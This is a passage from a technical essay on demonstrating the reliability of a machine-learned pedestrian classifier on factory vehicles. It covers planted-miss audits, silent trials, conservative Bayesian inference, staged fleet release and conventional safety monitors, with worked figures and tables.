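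| Detection probability shown | Planted misses, all noticed | Demands needed with no recorded miss | Fleet time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 73,800 | 8.9 months |
| 80% | 17 | 46,100 | 5.5 months |
| 90% | 36 | 41,000 | 4.9 months |
| 95% | 72 | 38,800 | 4.7 months |
| 99% | 368 | 37,300 | 4.5 months |

For this factory, 36 planted cases are reasonable, because doubling them would shorten the trial by only about eight days. If staff noticed just 50 of 100 planted misses, the audit would show a detection probability of at least about 40%, and meeting the target would take about 93,000 demands.

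The planted cases have to resemble real misses, including the difficult ones. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a similar audit of the scoring software in a benchmark for AI agents. Researchers planted seven classes of defect, one at a time, in each of three test settings, and their checks caught every class in every setting. But the classes included 21 variants in all, and detection was not perfect when counted by variant. The factory should plant crouching people and partly hidden people in dim light, as well as a mannequin standing in the middle of an aisle.

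### Auditing detection by independent review

A second team can also review a random sample of the encounters recorded as clean, but this works poorly when missed failures are rare. If the team reviews 300 of 30,000 encounters and finds no missed failure, it has shown with 95% classical confidence only that fewer than 1 in 100 clean entries is a missed failure. The factory's target is 100 times stricter, and meeting it this way would require reviewing about 30,000 encounters.

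The operator could have somebody review every encounter at the factory, since 30,000 encounters at 20 seconds each take about 170 hours to watch, or just over four working weeks for one person. The operator could also plant clips to measure how many misses the reviewer overlooks.

The operator of a larger fleet could concentrate on encounters in which the scanner detected something and the classifier did not. That would find most of the classifier's misses, provided the scanner does not miss the same people.

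Neither kind of review can find an encounter that never triggered a recording. To check the trigger, the second team needs randomly chosen stretches of continuous footage. A person is in a vehicle's path about once every 10 hours, so finding 36 encounters would take about 360 hours of footage, though reviewers could play most of it at high speed.

### Running a component silently

Engineers can test a component in real conditions without letting it act. They run it beside the system in control, feed it the same inputs and record its outputs. The factory's supplier could test a new classifier this way while the old one continued to stop the vehicles.

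Hospitals call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Clinicians treated the infants as usual without seeing the model's predictions. The researchers scored how well the model ranked kidneys that needed surgery above those that did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset but 0.50 in the silent trial.

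The patients in the trial were younger, and more of their affected kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for age and side hardly improved the score. The main cause was the image format. The original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files, some of them unprocessed. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the score rose to about 0.85. A test on stored images from the original dataset could not have revealed this problem.

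The trial also shows why the factory should record needless stops. In its failed state, the model predicted surgery for every kidney, so it missed none of the 136 examinations where surgery was needed, and a log of only dangerous failures would have been empty. Those 136 examinations came from only 45 patients. At 95% classical confidence, treating the examinations as independent would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 45, but counting each patient once supports a bound of only 1 in 15.

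Silent running is useful only if somebody establishes the right answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical performance scores, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against clinicians' findings on site. The factory could make a similar mistake by treating the old classifier's decisions as correct, because a person both classifiers missed would then count as a success.

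The larger limitation is that a silent component's decisions never affect the situations it meets next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same problem in tests that replay recorded drives. A car that departs slightly from the recorded path would soon meet situations that the recording does not contain, and the other drivers in the recording cannot react to the car.

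In the factory, the old classifier might stop the vehicle six metres from a person whom the new one has not yet detected. Because the vehicle has stopped, nobody can observe whether the new one would have detected the person at four metres, in time to stop. The supplier can reconstruct the rest of the encounter or, more cautiously, count it as a miss. Silent running also cannot show how workers would respond to a vehicle that stops more often. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside hospital record systems, treats silent testing as a check on data connections and accuracy. Measuring the effect on patients requires a separate evaluation in which the model's output influences care.

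Demands that the new classifier handles silently, without controlling the vehicle, can still contribute to the factory's count. Both classifiers receive the images they would have received in control, up to the point where one of them would have stopped the vehicle. The new classifier must run in the configuration that will later enter service, and the log must show which demands it handled silently.

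### Official incident reports

Public incident reports may seem an easier way to find failures. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current requirement, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, took effect in June 2025.

If a system fails to detect a pedestrian who then jumps clear, there is no crash to report, so the order does not capture the kind of silent failure that matters most in the factory's count. The reporting deadline starts when the company receives notice of a crash, so the data also depend on the company finding out. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, and others did the reverse. An analyst counting crashes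 by system type could therefore have put some in the wrong group.

Medical device rules require manufacturers to report some failures that hurt nobody. American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions likely to cause them if they recurred. The European Union's rules also cover incidents that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. But somebody has to recognise a failure before it can be reported, which is difficult when an algorithm misses a disease that doctors diagnose months later. Hospitals' own monitoring may not catch these failures either. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI in clinical use, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor their models in routine practice.

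Incident reports also lack a count of the demands that the component handled correctly. Ten reports could come from a thousand demands or ten million, so an assessor needs separate exposure data for the same configuration to calculate a failure rate. The reports are more useful as a source of planted cases. If another company's vehicle hit someone carrying a large box, the factory can plant a similar miss and test whether its own staff notice it.

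## Combining service evidence with what was known before

Even a careful log can be too short to support a claim by itself. The factory's fleet needs 3.6 months to collect 30,000 demands, and each new version of the classifier restarts the count. If the supplier released a version every two months, each would be replaced after about 16,700 demands. Even with no misses, that record would support a claim of only 1 miss in about 5,600 demands at 95% classical confidence, which falls short of the target of 1 in 10,000.

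The classical rule uses only the count. But the supplier usually knows something about a classifier before it enters service, from tests, its design and earlier products. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the service record. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure probabilities, and updates it with the observed demands. The prior affects the result more when the record is short.

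### Why a complete prior is hard to defend

A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of values, however narrow. An assessor may have grounds for being 90% sure that the classifier misses fewer than 1 person in 100,000, but probably has none for deciding how to spread the other 10%. Many assessors choose a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that such a curve adds assumptions nobody has justified. Those assumptions would be unimportant with plentiful data, but when the record contains few or no failures, the conclusion is very sensitive to them.

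Priors with the same average failure probability can give different levels of confidence in a component. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses three priors with an average of 1 in 10,000. The probability that the component fails no more often than that is 60% under one prior, 63% under another and 83% under the third.

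### The worst-case calculation

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then computes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give. Its simplest form requires an engineering goal ε, stricter than the target p, and the assessor's probability θ, before service begins, that the component's failure probability is at most ε.

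Suppose the classifier then handles n demands without a miss. A classifier with failure probability x does this with probability (1 − x)ⁿ, if demands are independent. The worst prior follows in three steps:

1. Probability θ belongs to values between 0 and ε. A clean run is least likely at ε, so placing all of θ there gives the claim the least help.
2. The remaining 1 − θ belongs to values above ε. Any of it placed between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst prior places all of it above p.
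3. Among the values above p, a clean run is most likely just above p itself. Doubt placed there survives the clean record best.

Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest probability that the classifier meets its target:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives the number of clean demands needed for confidence C:

n ≥ ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / ln[(1 − ε) / (1 − p)]

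When p and ε are small, the denominator is very close to p − ε.

In the factory, the target p is 10⁻⁴. Suppose the assessor sets ε at 10⁻⁵, ten times better than the target. With θ = 0.9, the assessor needs about 8,300 clean demands to reach 95% Bayesian confidence, which the fleet collects in a month. With θ = 0.5, the assessor needs about 32,700, more than the classical 30,000. The two methods need the same number when θ is about 0.56. The table gives the number of clean demands needed for the same confidence under other beliefs.

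| Prior probability θ that the goal is met | Goal of 1 in 1,000,000 | Goal of 1 in 100,000 | Goal of 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,500 | 8,300 | 14,900 |
| 0.7 | 21,200 | 23,300 | 41,900 |
| 0.5 | 29,700 | 32,700 | 58,900 |
| 0.1 | 51,900 | 57,100 | 102,800 |

Making the goal stricter than 1 in 100,000 hardly reduces the requirement, but setting it close to the target increases the requirement sharply. Zhao and colleagues also point out that no amount of failure-free service can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about values below it.

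The worst prior allows only two possible failure probabilities, which may look absurd. Salako and Muhammad argue that nobody has to believe this prior for it to matter, because the assessor's evidence does not exclude it and someone who did hold it could justify the same doubts after seeing the same record.

### Two meanings of 95%

CBI requires 8,300 demands rather than 30,000, but it supports a different conclusion from the classical method. The classical confidence level describes the test procedure, while CBI gives the assessor's probability that this particular classifier meets its target.

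With θ = 0.9, the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the target. In the worst case, 8,300 clean demands multiply those odds by about 2.1, giving 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. But a classifier exactly at the limit would get through that run without a failure 44% of the time, so the run alone gives only 56% classical confidence in the target. Most of the 95% comes from the assessor's prior belief. After 30,000 clean demands, the same assessor's Bayesian figure would be at least 99.3%.

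An assurance case that reports "95% confidence" from CBI should therefore state θ and ε next to it, along with the evidence for both.

### What could justify θ for a learned component

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor start with the fraction of similar systems that, after similar checks, turned out to meet the goal, and then lower it to allow for doubts about the data. If 18 of a supplier's 20 earlier detectors had missed fewer than 1 person in 100,000, the assessor might start near 0.9 and reduce it for differences in camera, training data and site.

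This history is hard to obtain. Showing with 95% classical confidence that a single detector met the goal takes about 300,000 demands without a failure, or three years of operation by the factory's fleet. Because ε is stricter than the target, a supplier rarely has enough counted demands to support it directly.

The assessor therefore has to draw on other kinds of evidence. Salako and Muhammad list independent test results, analyses of robustness, the quality of development and experience with comparable systems. None of these produces a value of θ by itself, so experts have to weigh them together. In one elicitation method, experts consider possible successes and failures and state how much each would surprise them. Analysts used formal elicitation of this kind in NUREG-1150, a study of risks at American nuclear plants, to estimate quantities for which they had too little data.

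The best argument for strong prior confidence may come from the architecture of the whole vehicle. Zhao and colleagues would base such confidence largely on simple safety subsystems without machine learning that engineers can verify by established methods. The factory's laser scanner could be one of these subsystems. But it would support a belief about how often the vehicle fails to stop, not about how often the classifier misses people, which would stay the same. For the classifier alone, a θ of 0.9 at 1 in 100,000 is ambitious, and the lower rows of the table may be closer to what a supplier can defend.

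The evidence for θ must also be separate from the service record. If the supplier used 5,000 silent demands to argue for θ = 0.9, it cannot count them again in n.

### Why freedom from faults is rarely available

For simple conventional software, an assessor can sometimes defend the stronger belief that the program may contain no faults. Then ε is zero and θ is the probability that the program has no faults. At the factory's target, this would reduce the number of demands needed only slightly, from 8,300 to 7,500. For a claim of 1 in 100,000 with θ = 0.9, about 74,700 clean demands would be enough for 95% confidence if ε were zero, but if ε were 1 in 100,000, the confidence could never rise above 90%.

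The possibility that a component is fault-free also helps with long-term predictions. A component with even a small failure probability will almost certainly fail if it runs for long enough, but a fault-free one never will. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that after a clean record, the worst-case probability of surviving any number of future demands never falls below the probability that the software is fault-free.

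This argument seldom applies to a learned component. Its network approximates an unknown relationship between images and right answers, using a finite set of examples and an imperfect sensor, so an engineer should expect some remaining error. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, accept that a simple reactor protection system might be perfect, but reject that possibility for driving software that relies on machine learning. The factory could still make the argument for a very simple backup channel with no learned part.

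### The effect on road testing

Using classical statistics, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with CBI, setting ε, the goal for the car's death rate, a hundred times lower than the human rate. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that the car met this goal would need 69 million miles, and one who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

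Even the lower figure requires a long test of a single unchanged system. It also depends on someone being 90% sure, before road testing, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues see a more practical use in industrial and agricultural vehicles that work in restricted areas, where targets are less strict. The factory's vehicles are in this group.

### After one miss

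Suppose an assessor has 95% Bayesian confidence in the factory's classifier after 8,300 demands without a failure, and the classifier then misses a person. Engineers find no design error, and the supplier attributes the miss to chance and asks to continue. How many more failure-free demands would restore the assessor's confidence?

If the assessor has stated only θ and ε, no amount of service evidence is enough after a miss. Those beliefs allow a good classifier to have no chance of missing anyone, and the worst prior places all of θ on that possibility. The miss rules this out, so the confidence falls to zero permanently.

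To recover from the miss, the assessor must also believe that the failure probability is at least some minimum. This belief helps, even though it assumes that the classifier is not too good, because if even good classifiers occasionally miss somebody, one miss does not prove that this classifier is bad. With a minimum of 1 in 1,000,000, the factory would need about 54,000 demands in total, including the miss. With a minimum of 1 in 100,000,000, it would need about 99,600. The classical formula for one failure gives 47,400.

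A single failure can therefore turn a strong prior from an advantage into a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, with θ = 0.9 and a minimum rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. If no deaths occur, their formula requires about 186 million miles, compared with 727 million for the classical rule. After one death, it requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all values as equally likely.

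Repairing a fault and restarting the count from zero can be more lenient than keeping the earlier record. Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, which shows that it is more conservative to count both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the repair changed nothing. Under a uniform prior, for example, 4,602 failure-free demands support a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be failure-free. With one failure in the record, the required total rises to 9,229. If the failure came at demand 1,000, the operator would need 8,229 more failure-free demands, compared with 4,602 after restarting the count.

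The 2025 paper then removes most of the detail from that uniform prior. It keeps only the probabilities of three ranges: up to 1 in 1,000,000, from there to 1 in 10,000, and everything above. The requirements for the same prediction become much larger:

| Failures in the record | Demands needed, complete uniform prior | Demands needed, three ranges only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
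| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The two columns start from compatible beliefs, but only one assumes a particular curve within each range. The difference between them is the extra confidence that comes from this assumption rather than from evidence.

### Whether the log separates false alarms from misses

Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a classifier that can fail by a false alarm or by a miss, when the claim limits the total of both. They prove four theorems, one for each combination of what the log records and what the assessor assumes. The log records either the type of each failure or only the number of failures. The assessor assumes either a minimum total error rate or a separate minimum rate for each type of failure.

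With no failures, all four give the same answer. To see what happens after a failure, suppose the factory made a claim about all of the classifier's decisions, counting both needless stops and missed people as errors. The target is an error rate below 1 in 10,000 decisions, and the assessor is 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The classifier then misses one person.

| Failure log | Minimum error rates assumed | Decisions needed for 95% Bayesian confidence |
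|---|---|---|
| Number of failures only | 2 in a million in total | 47,500 |
| Number of failures only | 1 in a million for each type | 47,500 |
| Type of each failure | 2 in a million in total | No number is enough |
| Type of each failure | 1 in a million for each type | 59,400 |

In the third row, confidence cannot recover after a miss because a minimum for the total error rate still allows a good classifier whose only errors are false alarms. Such a classifier never misses, so a single miss rules out the optimistic belief. Separate minimums for misses and false alarms exclude this case and make recovery possible, though it is slower than one would expect from a log that doesn't record error types.

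The gap can be far wider. In Salako and Muhammad's own example, each type of error has a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵. After about 9 × 10¹¹ clean classifications and one failure, an assessor whose log records error types, and who uses a separate minimum for each, needs roughly 10¹³ more clean classifications. An assessor whose log doesn't record error types appears to need about a thousandth as many.

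A supplier does not really get an easier requirement by not recording failure types. The CBI result is the worst case only for the data that enter the calculation, and leaving out a relevant fact can make it too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who doesn't know the types can stay on the safe side by calculating the confidence for every possible split and reporting the lowest. With two failures, the possible splits are two false alarms, two misses, or one of each. In the factory's table, reporting the lowest confidence replaces the first row with the third and the second with the fourth.

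The assessor must also defend the minimums. Salako and Muhammad cite large comparisons of pedestrian detectors, including one of 16 detectors on six datasets, in which even the best made errors. Such results make a very small nonzero minimum plausible if the task, camera, threshold and conditions are similar. They give weaker support for a particular minimum per encounter, because a vehicle's camera captures each person in many images. An assessor who cannot rule out a lower error rate has to reduce the minimum, possibly to zero, and accept that one failure may then invalidate the argument.

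The factory's actual target is simpler because it concerns misses alone, so its assessor needs only a minimum miss rate.

### When demands may depend on one another

The calculations so far treat demands as independent. Salako and Zhao let the assessor be unsure whether this is true. Their model has two unknowns, the probability x that a demand ends in failure and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another. Demands are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is larger, failures cluster, and so do successes.

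In the extreme case, λ is 1 and every demand has the same outcome as the one before. A component with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then complete a run of any length without failure with probability 0.9999, so clean demands after the first would be no evidence against that failure probability. In the factory, this could correspond to a long period of easy conditions or to a logging fault that hides every miss.

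Let φ be the assessor's prior probability that outcomes cluster. When φ is no more than 1 − θ, the worst-case confidence after a clean run is:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ + φ(1 − p)]

The last term does not shrink as n grows, but the terms with θ do. The factory's earlier beliefs, θ = 0.9 and ε = 10⁻⁵, give these results when φ is 1%:

| Clean demands | Fleet time | Lowest Bayesian confidence in the target |
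|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% |
| 10,100 | 1.2 months | 95% |
| 44,000 | 5.3 months | 98.1% |
| 155,500 | 19 months | 95% |
| 300,000 | 3 years | 82% |

Confidence falls in the later rows because a long record without misses makes it more likely that the conditions or the log are hiding them. In the worst case, even a classifier that meets the goal misses 1 person in 100,000, so about three misses should have appeared in 300,000 demands. If φ is 5% instead of 1%, the lowest confidence peaks at about 93% and never reaches 95%.

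This does not mean the operator should stop the count at 44,000 and report the best figure. More varied sites and planted misses would provide evidence against clustering. In Salako and Zhao's examples, allowing for outcomes that alternate more than chance would suggest had no noticeable effect on confidence after a clean run, so the effort should go into ruling out clusters.

Most of the problem disappears if the component may be free of faults. If ε were zero in the factory example, the lowest confidence with φ at 1% would rise towards 98.9% and stay there. Without an argument that a learned component may be fault-free, doubts about independence affect it more than they affect a simple protection system.

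A few failures can also help build confidence, because a record with both successes and failures cannot come from a component that repeats one outcome forever. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty in the long run. Each failure greatly increases the number of clean demands required, though, and consecutive failures increase it more than isolated ones. But if the failures are isolated and the prior probability of clustering is at least θ, the worst-case confidence is zero, no matter how many clean demands follow.

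### What "conservative" covers

A CBI result is the worst case only for the question it was calculated to answer. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a target differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, because a large failure probability worsens a prediction more than one just above the target. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior to answer the other question gives optimistic results. The factory's assessor must therefore repeat the optimisation if the customer asks for the chance of a year without a miss instead of confidence in the 1 in 10,000 target.

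The result is also conservative only under the chosen failure model. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, objects that using one failure probability for every mile ignores changes in weather, traffic and road type. His alternative gives each operating condition its own accident probability, and treats both that probability and how often the condition occurs as uncertain. In his invented examples, this model can be more pessimistic than CBI, and can even predict a higher accident probability after accident-free driving than before it.

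The factory could see the same effect if the assessor found from its log that people crouched in dim light far more often than assumed. A month without misses might slightly improve the estimate for each situation, while the larger share of difficult situations raised the overall miss rate. Salako and Muhammad reply that CBI would have been conservative in Popov's examples if it had included the operating conditions. That is true, but the assessor must still find out which conditions matter. A sensible approach for the factory is to use the simple formula only where conditions are reasonably uniform, and otherwise to divide the data by condition and calculate each slice separately.

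### The objection to θ

The main objection to CBI is that its result depends on θ, which someone has to judge. In the factory, lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the requirement from 8,300 demands to 32,700, even though the classifier and its record are the same. A supplier who wants early approval therefore has a reason to favour 0.9. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that eliciting such beliefs remains an open problem for Bayesian methods generally.

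They reply with sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor repeats the calculation for every reasonably defensible combination of θ, ε and the other beliefs. The exact values do not matter if the conclusion holds for all of these combinations. If it holds only for some, the assessor knows which belief needs better evidence.

The reply works well when the record is long. If ε is 10⁻⁵ and demands are independent, the factory's 75,000 clean demands give a confidence of at least 99.9% for θ = 0.9 and about 99% for θ = 0.1, so two assessors who disagreed sharply at the start would both accept the target. By then the record also easily satisfies the classical rule, so the prior is hardly needed.

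After 8,300 demands, the same two values of θ give 95% and about 19%. Sensitivity analysis shows this difference but not which value of θ is right. The case for relying on a short record is therefore only as strong as the justification for θ. The factory's assessor should agree on θ and ε, with written reasons, before anyone sees the first month's results.

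## Releasing in stages to limit risk while evidence accumulates

The factory's operator needs a service record to justify running all 500 vehicles, but can only build that record by running vehicles. Operators usually start with a few vehicles and add more while nothing goes wrong, which limits the early harm if the component turns out to be bad. It is hard to decide how far a stage without problems justifies the next one.

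### How far a clean record reaches

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turn this practice into a calculation. They do not try to show that a vehicle is safe for its whole life. They ask for a high enough probability of getting through the next limited period without a mishap, meaning whatever event the operator wants to avoid. The method has five steps:

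1. Choose the required probability of no mishap in the next period, such as 95%.
2. State P, the probability before service begins that the component will never cause a mishap.
3. Run a small stage of T demands. Continue only if it is free of mishaps.
4. Calculate the largest number of further demands, F, that still meets the requirement.
5. Run no more than F demands, add them to T if they are clean, and repeat from step 4.

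Step 4 uses a conservative Bayesian formula from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. If a faulty component fails with probability q per demand, the probability of F more clean demands after T clean ones is:

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ⁺ᶠ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵀ]

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes R lowest. That value is an intermediate one, at which a component could plausibly have passed the first stage but is likely to fail in the next. A component with a very high q would already have failed, and one with a very low q would probably survive the next stage too.

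The result depends almost entirely on P and on the ratio of F to T, which Bishop and colleagues call k. If P is 0.9, a clean record supports a 94% probability of no mishap over a period five times as long. Their table gives the P needed for other cases:

| Next period, as a multiple of the clean record | P for 90% probability of no mishap | P for 95% | P for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
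| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, P is almost equal to the required probability, so the service record adds almost nothing. The method is useful for modest extensions, where a clean record provides part of the evidence needed.

Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* gives a simple schedule with k = 5. One vehicle runs for a year without a mishap, which supports five more vehicle-years. If those are also free of mishaps, the six vehicle-years together support another 30. The chance of any mishap over the component's whole life is at most 1 − P, however many stages there are.

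A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation sooner than a fleet of constant size. If vehicles join at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a clean record that supports k times as much further operation covers only √(k + 1) − 1 times the period already elapsed. For k = 5 that is 1.45 times, compared with five times for a fleet of constant size. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years and then ten more join every month. The record supports 600 further vehicle-months, which would last the original five vehicles ten years but lasts the growing fleet about ten months.

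### The factory's first stage

The factory could begin with 20 vehicles for three months, which gives about 1,000 demands. Over that period, the expected number of missed stops is 0.1 if the classifier exactly meets its target of 1 miss in 10,000 demands, and 1 if it is ten times worse.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 1,000 demands | Chance of a clean stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
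| 1 in 10,000 (the target) | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

A stage of 1,000 demands without a miss practically rules out a classifier that misses 1 person in 100. It does not distinguish a classifier that meets the target from one that misses ten times as often, since the worse classifier would also pass more than a third of the time. By the zero-failure rule, the stage supports a claim no stronger than 1 miss in about 330 demands, with 95% classical confidence. The demands also come from one season and only the aisles the 20 vehicles used, so the operator should spread the vehicles over the routes that the full fleet will cover.

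More immediately, the small stage limits how many people a bad classifier can miss. In three months, a classifier ten times worse than the target would miss about 25 people if deployed across the whole fleet, but about one if deployed in 20 vehicles.

The operator has to adapt the formula to plan the second stage, because nobody can plausibly claim that a learned component will never miss. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing P with the probability that the failure rate is below some very small limit. Suppose the factory's assessor is 90% sure that the classifier misses no more than 1 person in 100,000, the belief used earlier for conservative Bayesian inference. The cautious calculation then assumes that even a good classifier misses 1 person in 100,000.

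The table shows how many vehicles could run in each three-month stage if the chance of any missed stop in the next stage must stay below 5%. The middle column is for a very simple component with a 90% chance of being free of faults.

| Stage | Vehicles, if the component may be free of faults | Vehicles, for the learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | About 30 |
| 3 | 240 | About 50 |
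| 4 | 500 | About 65 |

The 5% limit does not cover stage 1, because no clean record precedes it. The chance of a miss in that stage could be as high as 11%, so the operator needs other protection, such as the laser scanner and low speeds.

Under this rule, the learned classifier could never run on more than about 100 vehicles, however long its record, because even a good one would have a 5% chance of missing somebody in the roughly 5,000 demands that 100 vehicles meet in three months. The operator therefore has to change the criterion at some point from no missed stops to an acceptable rate of missed stops. After the four stages, the classifier would have met about 8,250 demands without a missed stop, almost the 8,300 that the same assessor needs for 95% Bayesian confidence in the target.

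All this depends on the assessor being 90% sure. An assessor who is only 50% sure could allow about 190 demands in stage 2, which the original 20 vehicles would encounter in two and a half weeks.

Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to small fleets doing well-understood work in controlled places such as factories and mines. For cars sold to the public, they would use it only in early operation. In their example, a decision-maker is 80% sure that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident during the trial. One test car runs for a month, then three, then nine. Those 13 vehicle-months justify another 39, which is 4.3 months for nine cars. The approximation holds only for about the first 100 vehicle-months.

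### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, argued in a talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), that using mishap-free testing to justify more testing on public roads exposes other road users to undue risk, and that arguing the system is "probably perfect" does not solve this problem. He said that phased releases, which developers often use to argue that an update is safe, have the same problem. A summary of his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), concludes that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix it.

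Suppose the supplier sends an update to 25 vehicles for a week before releasing it to the rest. Based on the factory's figures, those 25 vehicles would meet about 96 people. A version ten times worse than the target would have a 91% chance of getting through that week without a miss, and the supplier would then install it on the other 475 vehicles.

There is also an ethical disagreement about who should bear the risk. Strigini cites a RAND estimate by Kalra and Groves that introducing driverless cars when they reduce deaths by 10% would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they reduce deaths by 90%. In a presentation to San Francisco's county transportation authority, Koopman (2023) listed overstated industry claims, including the argument that future benefits justify taking chances, and urged a "do no harm" approach to deployment. The people hit in the early years may not be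 the ones later cars would save, and pedestrians have not agreed to take part in a trial.

Koopman proposes building confidence in the safety case, or assurance case, instead of in the number of miles driven. The developer first argues why the vehicle should be safe, then uses each stage to look for evidence that the argument is wrong. Bishop and colleagues describe related work by Koopman on tracking both accidents and earlier warning signs. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, adopts this approach and has developers update the safety case with feedback from operation.

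In the factory, the safety case might rest on two assumptions, that people rarely crouch in the aisles and that the scanner detects anyone the classifier misses. If the 20 vehicles met crouching people every day, the first assumption would be false, and the operator should stop expanding even if the classifier had not missed anybody. Such contradictions can appear within days, whereas a missed stop might take months. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) shows one way to quantify how observations from service change the risk. It takes the reliability of each safety barrier from the case made before deployment, updates it with those observations, and recalculates the risk for the whole system.

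The best reply to Koopman is that Bishop and colleagues' method combines exposure with P, which has to come from design, verification and testing, and permits very little exposure when P is low. A safety case can also be wrong in ways its writers cannot see, as the reuse of Ariane 4's software showed. People will be near the first vehicles whichever argument the developer uses, and a small first stage limits how many of them a mistaken safety case can hurt.

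The two approaches therefore complement each other, because the safety case supplies P and the staged release guards against its errors. The objection still applies in full to a developer who has little evidence beyond a clean record. It is also stronger on a public road than in the factory, where the operator can warn the workers, limit speeds and fit a scanner.

### Giving the learned component less to prove

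A developer can also reduce the risk of the early stages by adding a conventional monitor that overrides the learned component. The presentation *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* describes a design that assigns driving to the learned component and all the safety requirements to a monitor without machine learning. If the monitor detects an unsafe output or state, it shuts the learned component down. As long as the monitor works, a failure of the learned component affects drivability rather than safety.

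A car at speed can't simply switch off, so it needs a way to reach a safe place. In Salako and Muhammad's reference architecture, one channel proposes a manoeuvre, a checker approves or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. A factory vehicle can usually just stop, so its fallback is much simpler.

The checker needs strong evidence of its own because it has to work whenever a hazard arises. *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026) reports a model of motorway driving, based partly on recorded traffic, in which the chance of an accident within about 9,100 hours is roughly 80% even if an accident follows only one in a million correctly detected hazards.

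### Why the two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

Suppose the classifier and the laser scanner each miss 1 person in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both fail together in 1 demand in 1,000,000. But suppose all these misses involve people crouching under racks, who make up 1% of demands, and each system independently misses 1 in 10 of those people. The probability that both fail is then 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times as high.

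In general, let a be the classifier's miss probability in a given situation and b the scanner's. Averaged over all situations:

probability that both miss = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same situations are hard for both channels. Different sensors help reduce it, but Strigini points out that nobody knows how far the two channels' failures overlap, or how often situations where both fail occur.

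Retraining can change the overlap. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this with a simulated car. They saved a neural-network driver at five points in its training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the recorded drives with a conventional lidar monitor that could brake in the last two seconds before a crash.

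| Average over four traffic levels | Crashes per kilometre |
|---|---|
| Second version, with monitor | 0.154 |
| Fifth version, with monitor | 0.174 |
| Fifth version, predicted from the monitor's earlier success rate | 0.107 |

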